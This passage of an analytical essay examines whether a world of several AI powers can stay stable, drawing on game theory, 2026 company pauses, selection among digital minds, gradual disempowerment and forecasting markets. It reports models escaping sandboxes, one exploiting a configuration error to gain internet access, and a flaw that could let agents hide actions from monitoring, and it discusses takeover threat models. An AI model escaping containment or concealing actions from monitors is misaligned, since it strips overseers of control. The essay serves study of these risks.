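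Restraint is easier to sustain in a stag hunt than in a prisoner's dilemma because neither party wants to break an agreement it trusts the other to keep. In the last row of the table, a party that starts gets −1/2 whatever its rival does. A party that holds back can expect −3q/2, where q is the probability that its rival starts, so holding back is better if q is below one third. If a government believes there is an 80 per cent chance that its rival will try to cheat, inspections that catch and stop at least 59 per cent of such attempts would be enough to keep that government in the agreement. If the damage were 10 instead of 3/2, the threshold for q would rise to 90 per cent, and the government would hold back even without inspections.

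Both parties must believe the danger is high. If one thinks the damage is only 1/4, it will start its process regardless of what the other does. The other party, which thinks the damage is 3/2, then has reason to hold back only if its own process would add enough to the danger. A treaty between a frightened government and a confident one therefore needs penalties as well as inspections.

Conitzer compares the stag hunt to two tenants who both like candles and share a house that may be extremely flammable. If either lights a large candle and the house is flammable, it burns down. Neither tenant would take the risk if living alone, but each may take it if the other is going to light a candle anyway. He suggests they might get into this situation by habit, if they had always lit tiny candles and then only large ones were on sale. AI companies have similarly grown used to pushing ahead with less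 dangerous systems. A clear agreement about where the danger begins could break the habit.

The game has only one round, and Conitzer's broader complaint is that nobody understands the risks of self-improvement well enough to assign a value to r. The game can help identify what restraint depends on, but evidence of whether companies and governments will hold back has to come from their behavior.

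### How well restraint held in 2026

The leading AI companies stopped some of their work in 2026, usually after something had gone wrong. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reported in August that OpenAI had paused frontier training and moved resources to safety after an unreleased model escaped its sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain it. In September, another OpenAI research model used a configuration error to gain limited internet access. OpenAI again stopped training its most capable models and restarted 11 days later, on 1 October, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*.

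OpenAI used the pause to have teams of AI agents try to break out of their restricted environments, and it fixed the previously unknown flaws they found. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) adds that METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, found further weaknesses in a pilot review earlier in the year. One weakness could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI told the two organisations that it had fixed all the weaknesses affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified this.

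Such pauses show that a company will accept a short delay to repair a fault in its own systems, but not that it would let a rival overtake it. Semafor reported in February 2026 that Anthropic had dropped its pledge to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate, and would no longer pause unless it had a significant lead over its competitors.

Anthropic nevertheless took some steps later in the year that could reduce its lead. In September, Amodei argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that AI companies must slow the growth of capabilities so that safety work can keep up. *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (UA.News, 2026) reports that Anthropic has postponed the main training of its next flagship model by at least six weeks, from November to January. It has also moved dozens of engineers from capabilities to safety and related work. Smaller research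 projects continue and will make up for some of the delay.

Anthropic also promised to wait 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier before using it for capabilities research. The mathematician Olle Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, finds this absurdly short. He supposes that the decisive level of capability is six model generations away, in which case the waits would add up to 12 weeks. Amodei wants the law to impose an initial wait of 60 to 90 days on all frontier companies, which would add 12 to 18 months over six generations. Even that is an upper limit on the delay unless the regulator extends the waits, because the previous model can keep doing research in the meantime.

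Outsiders can't easily check any of this. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical blog post, points out that Anthropic is the only source for both the original training date and the new one, and that the company decides what counts as safety research. It also notes that Anthropic released new models on 9 November, ten days before its shares began trading. But the post also cites Amodei's statement that Anthropic probably lost much of a several-month lead by holding back the Mythos model from February to June. If he is right, that was a real sacrifice, though a company can still use an unreleased model in its own research.

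ABC News' *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says* (2026) contrasts Amodei's calls for a slowdown with METR's estimate that Anthropic's progress had nearly doubled in speed. The estimate covers a year that mostly preceded his September essay, so it shows how much momentum a slowdown has to overcome, but not whether the slowdown has failed.

Competition also seems to have weakened one promise about verification. Anthropic and then OpenAI agreed to give outside evaluators the same access as employees. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi judges that by December the companies were admitting evaluators but withholding some of the promised access, partly to protect trade secrets.

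Governments have agreed on less. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* describes the White House accord that leading technology companies signed in September as a voluntary commitment to internal controls, outside audits and oversight by company boards. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that, after a follow-up meeting on 3 December, the White House said the companies would hire external auditors by the end of the year and adopt minimum internal standards by 31 January 2027. These measures could help a regulator detect dangerous behaviour, but they don't limit how capable a model may become or how fast a company may build the next one.

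The United States and China agreed in September to hold a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" by November (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). In November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that Trump and Xi Jinping had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI. VOA notes that no written statement from the talks included this. *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, in The Straits Times, reports that Bessent also said the understanding would not affect the two countries' competition for AI supremacy, and that the US had tightened its limits on China's access to advanced chips that same week. Bessent described China as trying to build its own chip industry. If it succeeds, more factories will need monitoring under a future treaty on computing power.

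So far, companies have shown the most restraint when they could fix their own problems alone in a few weeks, and much less when they had to trust their competitors. The two governments had not agreed to any limit on AI capabilities by early December.

### A bridge or a permanent stop

A temporary pause has to last only until people have done something specific, such as learning to control more capable systems, while a permanent ban has to survive every future government. If a worldwide halt had a 3 per cent chance of collapsing each year, it would have a 74 per cent chance of lasting ten years but only about a 5 per cent chance of lasting a century.

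A temporary halt can work even if it isn't very stable. If researchers have a 5 per cent chance each year of solving the safety problem and the halt has a 3 per cent chance of collapsing, the solution comes first with a probability of 5/8, or about 63 per cent. If the yearly chance of solving the problem is only 2 per cent, the probability falls to 40 per cent.

Much of the dispute over how long to slow down is about how hard this research is. Amodei considers pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build advanced AI first, and he believes companies can build it safely. He favours checkpoints that a model must pass before it can advance. Lifland (2026) replies in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown. The American lead over China is much shorter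 than that, so he thinks a slowdown that long would probably require an international agreement.

Lifland wants to pause AI research as soon as possible, to gain time and to show China that the United States is serious. If negotiations fail and China seems determined to race, he would resume development, but only as fast as needed to avoid losing. His pause is conditional, like the choice to hold back in Conitzer's stag hunt. thezvi asks Amodei to say whether he would support an indefinite pause that included everyone. The answer would show how much of his opposition to a pause depends on competition and how much on the benefits he expects from AI.

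A pause that breaks down can leave the world in more danger than before it began. If algorithms improve by only 1.3 times a year during a ten-year halt, anyone who resumes training at the old scale will have nearly 14 times as much effective computing power as before. Capability might then jump suddenly, leaving less time to test each stage.

Even a successful pause or period of regulation is temporary if it ends with the world building the systems it had postponed. But it can change what happens next. Amodei says that slowing down is worthwhile only if companies use the time to improve security, alignment, testing and their understanding of how models work. If they do, extinction becomes less likely, and several powers may still be there to share control.

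UA.News reports that OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman have proposed flexible limits on how far superintelligence may exceed human intelligence, an approach between a temporary measure and a permanent ban. Such limits could let progress continue up to a ceiling that governments could later raise, but they would require a way to measure intelligence and someone to enforce them.

### Whether a lasting regulator would be a singleton

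A ban can be permanent only if its enforcer can stop the strongest country in the world and no later coalition can overthrow that enforcer. An organisation with that much power would be a singleton, even if it only ever used the power to regulate AI. The US National Project described by Barnett and Scher would create such a regulator most directly, by giving one country control over AI development everywhere. They rate its risk of bad lock-in as high.

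Bostrom's fourth difficulty becomes more serious the longer a ban lasts, because inspections of a few companies could grow into surveillance of everybody. In the example with a falling cap, inspectors at first have to watch data centres with about a thousand chips. If efficiency triples every year, they have to watch anyone with a single chip after a little more than six years. Controls on research would slow these gains, but they would require monitoring what scientists study and publish.

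A shorter halt, or one that the major powers enforce together, doesn't require a singleton. The United States and China could each inspect the other's data centres and jointly refuse to sell chips to countries that break the rules. They would still share power, but either could withdraw, which would return both to the choice in Conitzer's game.

A ban that its members can repeal leaves the future open, but they may eventually repeal it. If nobody can repeal it, the absence of superintelligence is locked in, even if countries can still change their governments, values and borders. A repealable ban could be part of muddling through if another middle state follows it. Whether one does depends on what the members have learned by then and whether any of them has been preparing in secret.

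## Whether competition wears down a plural world that keeps the peace

Strong defences, binding treaties or mutual fear might stop AI powers from conquering one another. People could still be displaced, because a group that keeps growing slightly faster than everyone else eventually holds almost everything without attacking anyone.

### Arnold's argument

Raymond Arnold (2025), in *Nice-ish, smooth takeoff probably kills us in a few decades*, addresses people who expect business to continue roughly as usual, only faster and messier. He grants them much of what they hope for and assumes that:

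- Superintelligent AI is moderately likely to be somewhat nice.
- Experiments on AI near human level tell developers a reasonable amount about how somewhat smarter systems will behave.
- People gain more control over superhuman AIs and use them to build defences that detect and stop runaway self-improvement.
- Governments can't agree on a global halt or on central control of AI development.
- Nobody fully solves alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals people intend, before groups of powerful but only partly aligned AIs dominate the solar system.

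He also supposes that an early agreement protects Earth and that something like property rights survives. His guess is that most biological humans would still die, or die out, 10 to 80 years later. He includes milder versions, in which people have their minds uploaded without clearly agreeing to it, or have to give up their humanity much faster than they would like. The argument has five steps:

1. Digital minds are easy to copy and modify.
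2. At least one lineage of minds sets out to spread as fast as it can.
3. The solar system's free resources run out, and rivals have already claimed or are contesting the rest of the universe.
4. No single authority or coalition is in charge.
5. Evolution then acts on everything that copies itself, and the lineages keenest to acquire resources end up with more of them.

Arnold illustrates the competitive pressure with Factorio, a video game about building factories on an alien planet. He tried not to harm the native creatures, but the only oil he could find was in the middle of one of their colonies. He eventually found another field, but lost a lot of time. A less scrupulous player would have taken the first field and got ahead. His historical examples are better evidence. The United States kept taking land from native peoples as it spread across the continent, which shows that human values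 don't reliably protect a much weaker group. But those peoples survived, so the example is stronger evidence that weaker groups will be dispossessed than that they will be wiped out.

The first AIs might behave better than people, since they could edit themselves to feel no temptation. Arnold replies that their successors would have to stay that way too. If digital minds run a hundred times faster than people, they would go through 3,000 years of history in 30 calendar years.

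He offers the conclusion as a moderately confident guess in the absence of new information. He says he has "tons of model uncertainty", considers 80 years very unrealistic, and also doubts the favourable assumptions.

In Arnold's scenario, several powers could keep sharing the world after ordinary humans were gone, as they could after some AI takeovers. His argument therefore counts against a future in which ordinary humans keep muddling through, even if several powers always remain.

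### The dream time

Arnold takes the dynamics from Robin Hanson's essay *This is the Dreamtime* (2009), which Hanson revisits 15 years later in *Dreamtime Drift*. In the original essay, Hanson compares the present with the distant past and future. He argues that our distant ancestors lived close to subsistence in fragmented, slowly growing societies, and that our distant descendants will too. People in such societies can't sustain behaviour that doesn't help them survive and multiply. Wealth now protects people from the consequences of their mistakes, so they can live long and happily with false beliefs and values that evolution wouldn't favour. First Things' *The Delusional Future of Free Association* quotes Hanson's prediction that our descendants will shake their heads at how few children rich people had. Arnold adds that the same wealth allows kindness to outsiders and beautiful but inefficient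 buildings.

Bostrom made a similar argument in *The Future of Human Evolution* (2004). He described futures in which evolution keeps producing complex, intelligent organisation but gradually eliminates everything people care about. Minds that spend time on play, art or love might lose to minds that only work. Minds might also hand over one function after another to more efficient modules until nothing conscious remained. He concluded that, under certain conditions, only a globally coordinated policy to change which traits evolution favours could prevent this.

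Arnold shares the worry about consciousness. He expects strategic thinking to survive because it wins contests, but sees no strong reason why winning should require feelings. Arnold gets the impression that Hanson regards the outcome as good, or at least fine. As Arnold recalls, when critics call such a future horrifying, Hanson asks whether they oppose anything ever changing, and points out that preventing it would take an absurd amount of power. Arnold agrees that it would, and concludes that the problem is hard. In *Dreamtime Drift*, however, Hanson admits that he hadn't thought enough about how hard and painful the return to subsistence might be.

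### How fast selection works

The speed of this process depends mostly on the size of the advantage. Suppose that minds which expand as fast as they can start with 1 per cent of all resources, and that their holdings grow 5 per cent a year relative to everyone else's. After t years, the ratio of their holdings to everyone else's is

(1/99) × 1.05ᵗ

They hold half of everything when 1.05ᵗ reaches 99, which takes ln 99 / ln 1.05, or about 94 years.

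| Yearly advantage | Years from 1% to half | Years from one in a million to half |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 94 | 283 |
| 20% | 25 | 76 |
| 50% | 11 | 34 |

Arnold gives no growth rates. A type that starts with a 1 per cent share would need a yearly advantage of 58 per cent to reach half in 10 years, or 6 per cent to reach half in 80. Starting with a share ten thousand times smaller only triples the time, which is why Arnold thinks a single expansive lineage is enough.

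Other minds and people don't necessarily lose anything at first. Suppose that everyone else keeps 99 units of resources while the expanders grow from 1 unit to 99. The total nearly doubles, and nobody gets poorer. But if no free resources are left by then and the expanders keep the same relative advantage, everyone else has only about 2 units after another 94 years. The danger to human life therefore begins only when free resources have run out and the expanders can buy or seize what others hold. A commenter on Arnold's post notes that if the owners of a region could defend it against any attack, they would still lose their chance at the rest of the universe but wouldn't go extinct.

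The calculation also assumes that successors inherit the wish to expand. If 5 per cent of the expanders' holdings pass each year to minds that don't share that wish, the loss cancels the growth. Human children often don't want the same things as their parents. Arnold says that groups that aim for large families, such as the Hutterites, aren't currently coming to dominate culture, though that could change. Digital copying would make inheritance far more reliable, since the methods that could preserve a dictator's goals would work just as well for a lineage that wants to expand.

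The advantage must also last. If it starts at 5 per cent a year but shrinks by 3 per cent of its value each year, perhaps because others copy the expanders' methods, the expanders' share levels off at about 5 per cent of all resources.

Finally, competition wears down a plural world only if nobody enforces a limit on the expanders. A yearly levy of just under 5 per cent on their holdings would cancel a 5 per cent advantage and keep their share at 1 per cent. An advantage of 50 per cent would need a levy of one third. But selection would favour any expanders who evaded the levy. If a fifth of them escaped the smaller levy, and their successors did too, these evaders would still hold half of all resources after about 127 years.

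### Whether capable AIs would agree on a limit

Arnold accepts that superintelligent minds would probably see what selection was doing to them and could agree to stop it. He would count that as a solution, but he worries that they might act too late. The minds that care about anything besides expansion have to act while they are still dominant, and a delay of one calendar year might allow hundreds or thousands of subjective years of evolution. In the example with a 50 per cent advantage, they lose their majority after 11 years.

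Early on, however, the enforcers have a large advantage. When expanders hold 1 per cent of all resources, the others have 99 times as much, and several powers could collect the levy together without a single ruler. Arnold thinks a permanent safeguard would need both strength and the judgement to allow strange but valuable developments, including some that involve a little expansion. He has seen no convincing picture of a lasting good future without some "pretty godlike" process. A levy agreed among rivals wouldn't meet that standard, but it would give them more time, and they could revise it.

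Another commenter on the post defends muddling through because the distant future is too hard to predict. Someone who saw the first industrial steam engines in 1712 might have guessed that they would power mills and ships, but couldn't have foreseen aircraft, nuclear weapons or the internet. The commenter argues that any detailed plan made then for a permanently good future would have failed, and might have done harm if it had changed anything drastically. The commenter also fears that centralised control would begin with today's rulers and leave no escape.

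Arnold largely accepts the warning. He lists failures of foresight himself, including the attempt to make slavery less bad with the cotton gin, which increased demand for slaves. But he thinks people can still rule out some approaches in advance. He concedes that they might muddle through until they find lasting safeguards, and his own ideas for getting those safeguards look to him like some kind of muddling through. The commenter would hesitate to call a good outcome even likely. The two disagree about how much to plan, and the commenter's case for modest planning gives no reason to think that a middle state will last.

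### How people could lose influence without any expanders

Competition could also push people aside even if no minds try to fill the universe. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that economies, states and cultures serve people fairly well largely because they need people. Voters and consumers deliberately steer these systems, but the need for human work and cooperation matters more, and it is easy to overlook because it has always been there.

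Wages have made up about 60 per cent of American output for over a century, and consumer spending about 70 per cent. People can buy what they want mainly because they earn money by doing useful work. If AI does that work better and more cheaply, a company that insists on human decisions loses business to one that doesn't. Expectations speed up the change, because people stop training for a profession they expect AI to take over, and employers then need AI to fill the gap.

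At first people might grow richer while their share of economic power shrank, which Kulveit and colleagues call relative disempowerment. In absolute disempowerment, AI systems outbid people for land, energy and raw materials until people struggle to meet basic needs.

States need taxes, soldiers and officials, which has encouraged governments to educate their citizens and give them rights, and has allowed soldiers and officials to refuse orders. Kulveit and colleagues compare an AI-powered state to countries that live on oil revenue, whose governments depend less on taxpayers and can buy the loyalty of elites and the army. An AI-powered state could also do without human soldiers and police.

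Culture has so far needed human hosts, so an ideology that ruined the communities that adopted it tended to disappear with them. AI systems could keep creating and spreading such an ideology after people had stopped. Microsoft's Bing chatbot provides a small example. In early 2023, it developed a volatile personality called Sydney. Users posted its conversations online, the posts became training data, and later models from other companies could easily slip into the same personality. The pattern did little harm, but it spread partly because AI systems reproduced it so easily.

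Kulveit and colleagues argue that relying on the state to protect people from the economy, or on culture to restrain the state, can move the problem elsewhere. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that wages fall from 60 units of income to 10 and the state pays people the missing 50 from taxes on AI. They can buy as much as before, but five-sixths of their income now depends on a government that no longer needs their work. A state that protects its citizens from manipulative AI content gains power over what they read. Giving citizens more power over the state instead makes the state more vulnerable to whoever shapes their opinions. Companies that profit from AI can also spend some of the profit on lobbying and advertising, as the tobacco industry did for decades.

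Selection also acts on companies, governments and ideas, and it can do so even if each AI system does exactly what its owner asks. Aligning individual systems therefore wouldn't solve the problem, and Kulveit and colleagues know of no concrete, plausible plan that would.

### Whether adoption would be slow or people would resist

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor dispute the competitive pressure itself. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they expect AI to spread over decades, as electricity did, because organisations have to redesign their work around it and fields where mistakes are dangerous adopt new tools slowly. They expect more and more human jobs to consist of directing and checking AI. Companies would have a commercial reason to keep these checks, since customers and regulators punish unreliable systems. For example, the cautious self-driving car company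 Waymo expanded, while its rival Cruise collapsed after a serious accident.

METR's finding that AI research at Anthropic has sped up doesn't refute this reply, because a laboratory can automate its own programming much faster than hospitals or courts can hand over decisions. But if removing people eventually becomes advantageous, slow adoption only delays disempowerment. The reply therefore depends mainly on the claim that the benefits of human control will continue to outweigh its disadvantages. That claim is easier to believe while AI systems make mistakes that people can catch. When human review slows work down, as it does at Anthropic, a company has a reason to automate the review.

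Jedlička (2026) objects in *Why do we need social singularity?* that *Gradual Disempowerment* includes only feedback that makes matters worse. In his view, it describes a society sliding towards catastrophe without meaningful opposition, although history is full of conflict over new technologies. People also respond to what they expect. If customers believe that a bank will fail, they withdraw their money and cause it to fail. Similarly, fear of AI could produce strikes, political movements and new laws before the feared systems exist. Local opposition to American data centres fits this description.

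The criticism is only partly fair. Kulveit and colleagues ask whether people would notice and organise, and they explain how economic and political pressure could defeat them. But they don't estimate how strong the opposition would be, so they show only that resistance could fail, not that it will. Jedlička expects resistance to make history branch, reverse or change suddenly, so he doesn't promise stability either. He thinks the anticipation of advanced AI might cause the greatest disruption.

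Boaz Barak, who co-wrote *Five Worlds of AI*, describes how resistance could go wrong in *It's 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?* (2026). He guesses that a bad outcome would most likely come from a "hot mess" of several moderate problems. In his example, job losses turn the public against AI and slow the construction of data centres, so computing power becomes scarce and companies reserve it for their richest clients. After a terrorist attack that involves AI, the American government keeps new models for itself and the laboratories. China starts a secret programme, both sides become afraid, and one of them strikes first. Each reaction is understandable, but together they push the world out of its intermediate state.

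### A middle state that restores itself

*The Emergence of Weak, Despotic and Inclusive States* (2017), by the economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson, models resistance that keeps a society in balance. In the model, the state and civil society each invest in their own strength. Each gains most from investing when they are closely matched, because a small improvement can then change who prevails. If one falls far behind, extra effort achieves little, so it invests less and falls further behind.

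A society can therefore end up in three places, depending on where it starts. If the state starts out much stronger than society, it becomes despotic. If society starts out much stronger, the state stays weak. If neither is much stronger, the two keep matching each other and both grow strong. Acemoglu and Robinson call this middle region the narrow corridor in their 2019 book of that name. One of their examples is ancient Athens, where citizens could vote once a year to exile a politician who had become too powerful. A society can also leave the corridor, and Acemoglu and Robinson describe how Germany's Weimar Republic did.

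A simplified version with invented numbers shows what AI could do. Suppose society each year closes a fifth of the gap between its strength and the state's, but gives up once the gap exceeds 20 points. If a shock puts the state 15 points ahead, the gap shrinks to 12 points after one year and about 5 after five. If the shock puts the state 25 points ahead, the gap keeps growing. Now suppose AI also adds a few points to the state's lead every year.

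| Points AI adds each year | Share of the gap society closes each year | Where the gap would settle | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 5 | Stays in the corridor |
| 3 | 20% | 15 | Stays in the corridor |
| 5 | 20% | 25 | Leaves in year 8 |
| 3 | 10% | 30 | Leaves in year 11 |

A steady push moves the resting point towards the edge but doesn't necessarily end the balance. At a gap of 15 points, a sudden shock of 6 is enough to end the balance, whereas a society without the push could survive a shock of 19. A short push is less dangerous. If AI adds 5 points a year for only five years, the gap peaks at about 17 and then closes. AI could also bring the edge closer. If people give up at 12 points because strikes and protests no longer work, the society that would have settled at 15 leaves the corridor in year 8.

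Several changes that Kulveit and colleagues describe would have these effects. A state that needs neither workers nor soldiers has less to fear from a strike or a mutiny. Barak adds that AI systems working for a tax authority wouldn't leak, blow the whistle or resign if a government told them to pursue its opponents. He also notes that legislatures and courts have been slower to adapt to AI than the executive. He considers a permanent underclass untenable as long as democracy lasts, because dislike of AI unites American voters across party lines. That shared dislike only helps if voters can still make the government respond.

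AI could strengthen society as well. Barak wants courts, legislators, journalists and citizens to have powerful AI for oversight. An AI monitor can read huge volumes of documents meant to hide wrongdoing, and its operators can erase its memory afterwards, so a government could let it see more secrets than it would show a human inspector. If such tools strengthened society each year as much as AI strengthened the state, the push would disappear. The width of the corridor therefore depends partly on who gets access to the best systems, and government restrictions meant to prevent misuse could narrow it.

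Competition between countries could narrow the corridor further. In Acemoglu and Robinson's model, the balanced society ends up with the strongest state, so rivalry abroad needn't favour despots. But that advantage depends on what free and active citizens contribute. If AI replaces most of their contribution, a country whose government excludes its citizens might grow as fast as one whose government consults them, or faster. A lasting advantage of 5 per cent a year would then compound among countries as it does among minds, unless the countries agreed to limit what they automate.

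## How to put probabilities on the outcomes for a chosen time horizon

Arms races, treaties and competition for resources all affect the attractor-state argument through the same few quantities. These are the chance that the world leaves the middle states in a given decade, where it goes when it leaves, and whether that chance falls over time. Anyone with a view on them can work out what it implies for a particular date:

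1. Choose the date.
2. Define each state by something an observer could check on that date.
3. Give each exit a probability per decade, and say whether it will fall, rise or stay the same.
4. Change one assumption at a time to find out which ones matter.
5. Report the chance that the world is still in a middle state on the chosen date, next to the shares it would reach in the end.

### Defining the states

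Extinction is the easiest state to define. Sienicki and Sienicki use the strict biological test that no member of *Homo sapiens* is alive, so a catastrophe that killed billions but left survivors would not count. Lock-in is harder to check because it is a claim about the future. A workable substitute is to check whether one authority has controlled every leading AI system and every major army for at least ten years, though some regimes that met this test would later fall.

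*AI and the Next Global Order*, a questionnaire from the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, includes two measures that would work for the middle states. One is how many actors can build the most advanced AI systems. The other is whether a binding treaty on such systems is in force, with more verification than voluntary reporting.

If the middle is defined too narrowly, the definition alone makes it unlikely to last. Suppose the world counts as being in the middle only while ten particular institutions survive, such as today's largest AI companies and a few alliances. If each has an independent 5 per cent chance of disappearing per decade, the chance that all ten last 50 years is only about 8 per cent. But power might still be shared, and the future still open, after any one of them disappeared.

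### A forecast for 50 years ahead

The table applies the procedure to a world with one middle state, using invented exit rates. In the first row, the world has a 6 per cent chance of entering lock-in and a 4 per cent chance of extinction each decade. Each of the other rows changes one thing.

| Assumption | Middle after 50 years | Lock-in after 50 years | Extinction after 50 years | Final shares (middle, lock-in, extinction) |
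|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% leave every decade | 59% | 25% | 16% | 0, 60, 40 |
| Both rates fall by a fifth each decade | 71% | 18% | 12% | 60, 24, 16 |
| Both rates are twice as high | 33% | 40% | 27% | 0, 60, 40 |
| Only the extinction rate falls by a fifth each decade | 63% | 25% | 12% | 0, 85, 15 |
| 30% leave in the first decade, then 5% per decade | 57% | 26% | 17% | 0, 60, 40 |

In the first row, the intermediate future is certain to end eventually, but it will probably last 50 years. The final shares alone don't show that it will end soon.

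The first and last rows give almost the same results after 50 years, although in the last row most of the danger comes in the first decade. After 300 years, however, the middle has a 4 per cent chance of surviving in the first row and a 16 per cent chance in the last. Different assumptions about when the danger comes can therefore give similar results at a single horizon, so the calculation is worth repeating for a second date.

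A forecaster who can't choose between the first three rows can weight them. With weights of 50, 30 and 20 per cent, the middle has a 57 per cent chance of lasting 50 years and an 18 per cent chance of lasting for ever. All of that 18 per cent comes from the row in which both rates fall.

Forecasters can check some of the rates against events long before the 50 years are over. For example, in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), a panel estimated the chances that large economies would slide into authoritarian rule and that a major government would restrict the release of an AI model. Neither event would end the intermediate state, but both affect how likely the world is to leave it and in which direction.

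### How Jurkovic reaches 58 per cent

Nikola Jurkovic's *Outcomes of the Geopolitical Singularity* gives a 17 per cent probability to control by one nation, 25 per cent to lasting multipolarity and 58 per cent to existential catastrophe, meaning that humanity is destroyed or disempowered. These figures come from two guesses about what the leading AI project will attempt and two about how safe each attempt is.

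| What the leading project attempts | Chance of the attempt | Chance that it avoids catastrophe | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control by one nation | 2/3 | 1/4 | 1/6, or 17% |
| Shared power | 1/3 | 3/4 | 1/4, or 25% |

The remaining 58 per cent is the probability of catastrophe. Jurkovic gives attempts at dominance worse odds because he expects a rushed project to cut corners on safety. If such attempts avoided catastrophe half the time, the probabilities would be 33 per cent for control by one nation, 25 per cent for shared power and 42 per cent for catastrophe. With his original odds, but a leading project equally likely to attempt dominance or shared power, they would be 12.5, 37.5 and 50 per cent. The 58 per cent figure is therefore no more reliable than the guess that two-thirds of leading projects would try to dominate.

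The table also has no row for an attempt at dominance that ends in shared power, although Jurkovic describes one. In that story, other nuclear states discover a secret project and force its owner to join a multinational one. If a third of the non-catastrophic attempts at dominance ended this way, control by one nation would fall to 11 per cent and multipolarity would rise to 31 per cent. He also leaves out a future in which nobody ever builds superintelligence, an outcome he considers very unlikely.

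Jurkovic believes the present balance between nations can't last long. He puts the probability of superintelligence by the end of 2031 at around 50 per cent and expects the world to settle soon afterwards, or even before. A moratorium or a standoff based on mutual sabotage might hold for a while, but he doesn't expect either to delay superintelligence by more than a few decades. He doesn't estimate how likely either is to end in a given year, which matters a great deal over a 50-year horizon. A pause with a 3 per cent yearly chance of collapse, for example, would have a 22 per cent chance of lasting 50 years.

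Even so, he treats multipolarity as a possible stable outcome. He defines it as a world in which no nation gains a decisive strategic advantage before the end of the century, and gives it a 60 per cent chance if catastrophe is avoided. He therefore agrees with the attractor-state argument that the present situation will end, but not that it must end in extinction or the rule of a single power.

Whether this 25 per cent counts as a middle state depends on which version of multipolarity occurs. In one of his stories, the nuclear powers build a single superintelligence that serves all their governments, whose wishes then shape the rest of history. That looks like lock-in with control shared among several governments. In another, the leading nation gives up its advantage and gives everyone a roughly equal say, which could leave the future much more open.

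People who expect the world to muddle through can count the 25 per cent as support because several powers survive, and defenders of the attractor-state argument can count it because the world has settled. A forecaster has to put each case in only one category, for instance by checking whether the powers can still change the terms of their agreement. If they can't in half of those cases, Jurkovic's figures become 12.5 per cent for an intermediate future, 29 per cent for lock-in of either kind and 58 per cent for catastrophe.

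### Forecasts that include intermediate worlds

Some forecasting sites let people choose intermediate outcomes directly. Metaculus' *Which of Scott Aaronson's five AI worlds will come to pass?* (2024) uses the five worlds described by Aaronson and Barak and resolves in 2050. Manifold, a play-money prediction market, has two markets on the same worlds, *Which Scott Aaronson AI world will come to pass?* and *Which AI future will we get?*, both with a horizon of 2150. The table gives two readings of the second market, taken when 55 and 69 people had traded in it.

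| World | Metaculus, 2050 | Manifold, first market, 2150 | Manifold, second market, 55 traders | Manifold, second market, 69 traders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI-Fizzle | 11.8% | 10% | 0.7% | 6% |
| Futurama | 27.1% | 36% | 38% | 36% |
| AI-Dystopia | 24.7% | 9% | 18% | 9% |
| Singularia | 20% | 38% | 34% | 19% |
| Paperclipalypse | 16.5% | 7% | 9% | 30% |
| First three together | 64% | 55% | 57% | 51% |

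The Metaculus column dates from July 2025, when 230 people had made forecasts. By November 2025, 245 people had made forecasts, giving 30.6 per cent to Futurama, 24.4 per cent to AI-Dystopia and 19 per cent to Singularia.

Civilisation carries on in recognisable form in the first three worlds, and forecasters gave them a combined probability of more than half every time. If AI-Dystopia counts as lock-in rather than as an intermediate future, the intermediate share on Metaculus in July 2025 drops from 64 to 39 per cent. AI-Fizzle, in which AI disappoints, provides little evidence about whether a world with advanced AI can last. If AI-Fizzle is excluded, Futurama and AI-Dystopia together have 59 per cent of the remaining probability.

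The forecasts for the two horizons suggest that the exit rate will fall. A 64 per cent chance of still being in the middle in 2050 implies about a 17 per cent chance of leaving it each decade. At that rate, the chance of still being there in 2150 would be about 10 per cent, but traders in the first Manifold market put it at 55 per cent. If both groups were right, a world still in the middle in 2050 would have an 86 per cent chance of staying there for another century. However, the forecasts come from different groups, which may disagree about the chance of leaving the middle before 2050.

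These numbers are also weak evidence because traders have little to gain from correcting them. The creator of the first Manifold market notes that 2050 and 2150 are too late for profit-seeking bets, and the creator of the second calls it as much an opinion poll as a prediction market. In the second market, Paperclipalypse rose from 9 to 30 per cent between the two readings, while the total for the first three worlds changed by only six points. Traders' views on how intermediate futures might end seem much less stable than their views on whether they will.

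Another Metaculus question, *Will transformative AI result in a singleton?* (2023), leaves out extinction and covers only two outcomes, a singleton or a multipolar world. In October 2024, its 54 forecasters put the chance of a singleton at 50 per cent. Using that figure in a model with three outcomes requires first subtracting the futures in which nobody survives.

Surveys with shorter horizons often leave out the extreme outcomes. Brandt and Segal, in *How Experts Think AI Will Change the Global Balance of Power*, report a CFR survey from April to June 2026 about the world in 2035, with 362 responses. Respondents used a slider to say how many actors would be able to build the most advanced AI. About 46 per cent expected this ability to stay concentrated and 54 per cent expected it to spread to dozens of actors. Only 10 per cent answered near the midpoint. The answers clustered around two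 outcomes, both of them middle states. Respondents also ranked four futures by stability, and none of the four involved extinction or permanent rule by one power.

The CFR results also show why an average can mislead, since one near the middle of the slider would describe a world that hardly anyone expected. When there are several outcomes, their median probabilities may not add up to 100 per cent. If three forecasters are each certain of a different outcome, the median for every outcome is zero. Means do add up to 100 per cent, though a few extreme answers can move them a long way. On Metaculus' *Five years after AGI, will humans be extinct?*, the median in October 2024 was 1 per cent and the mean was 13.2 per cent.

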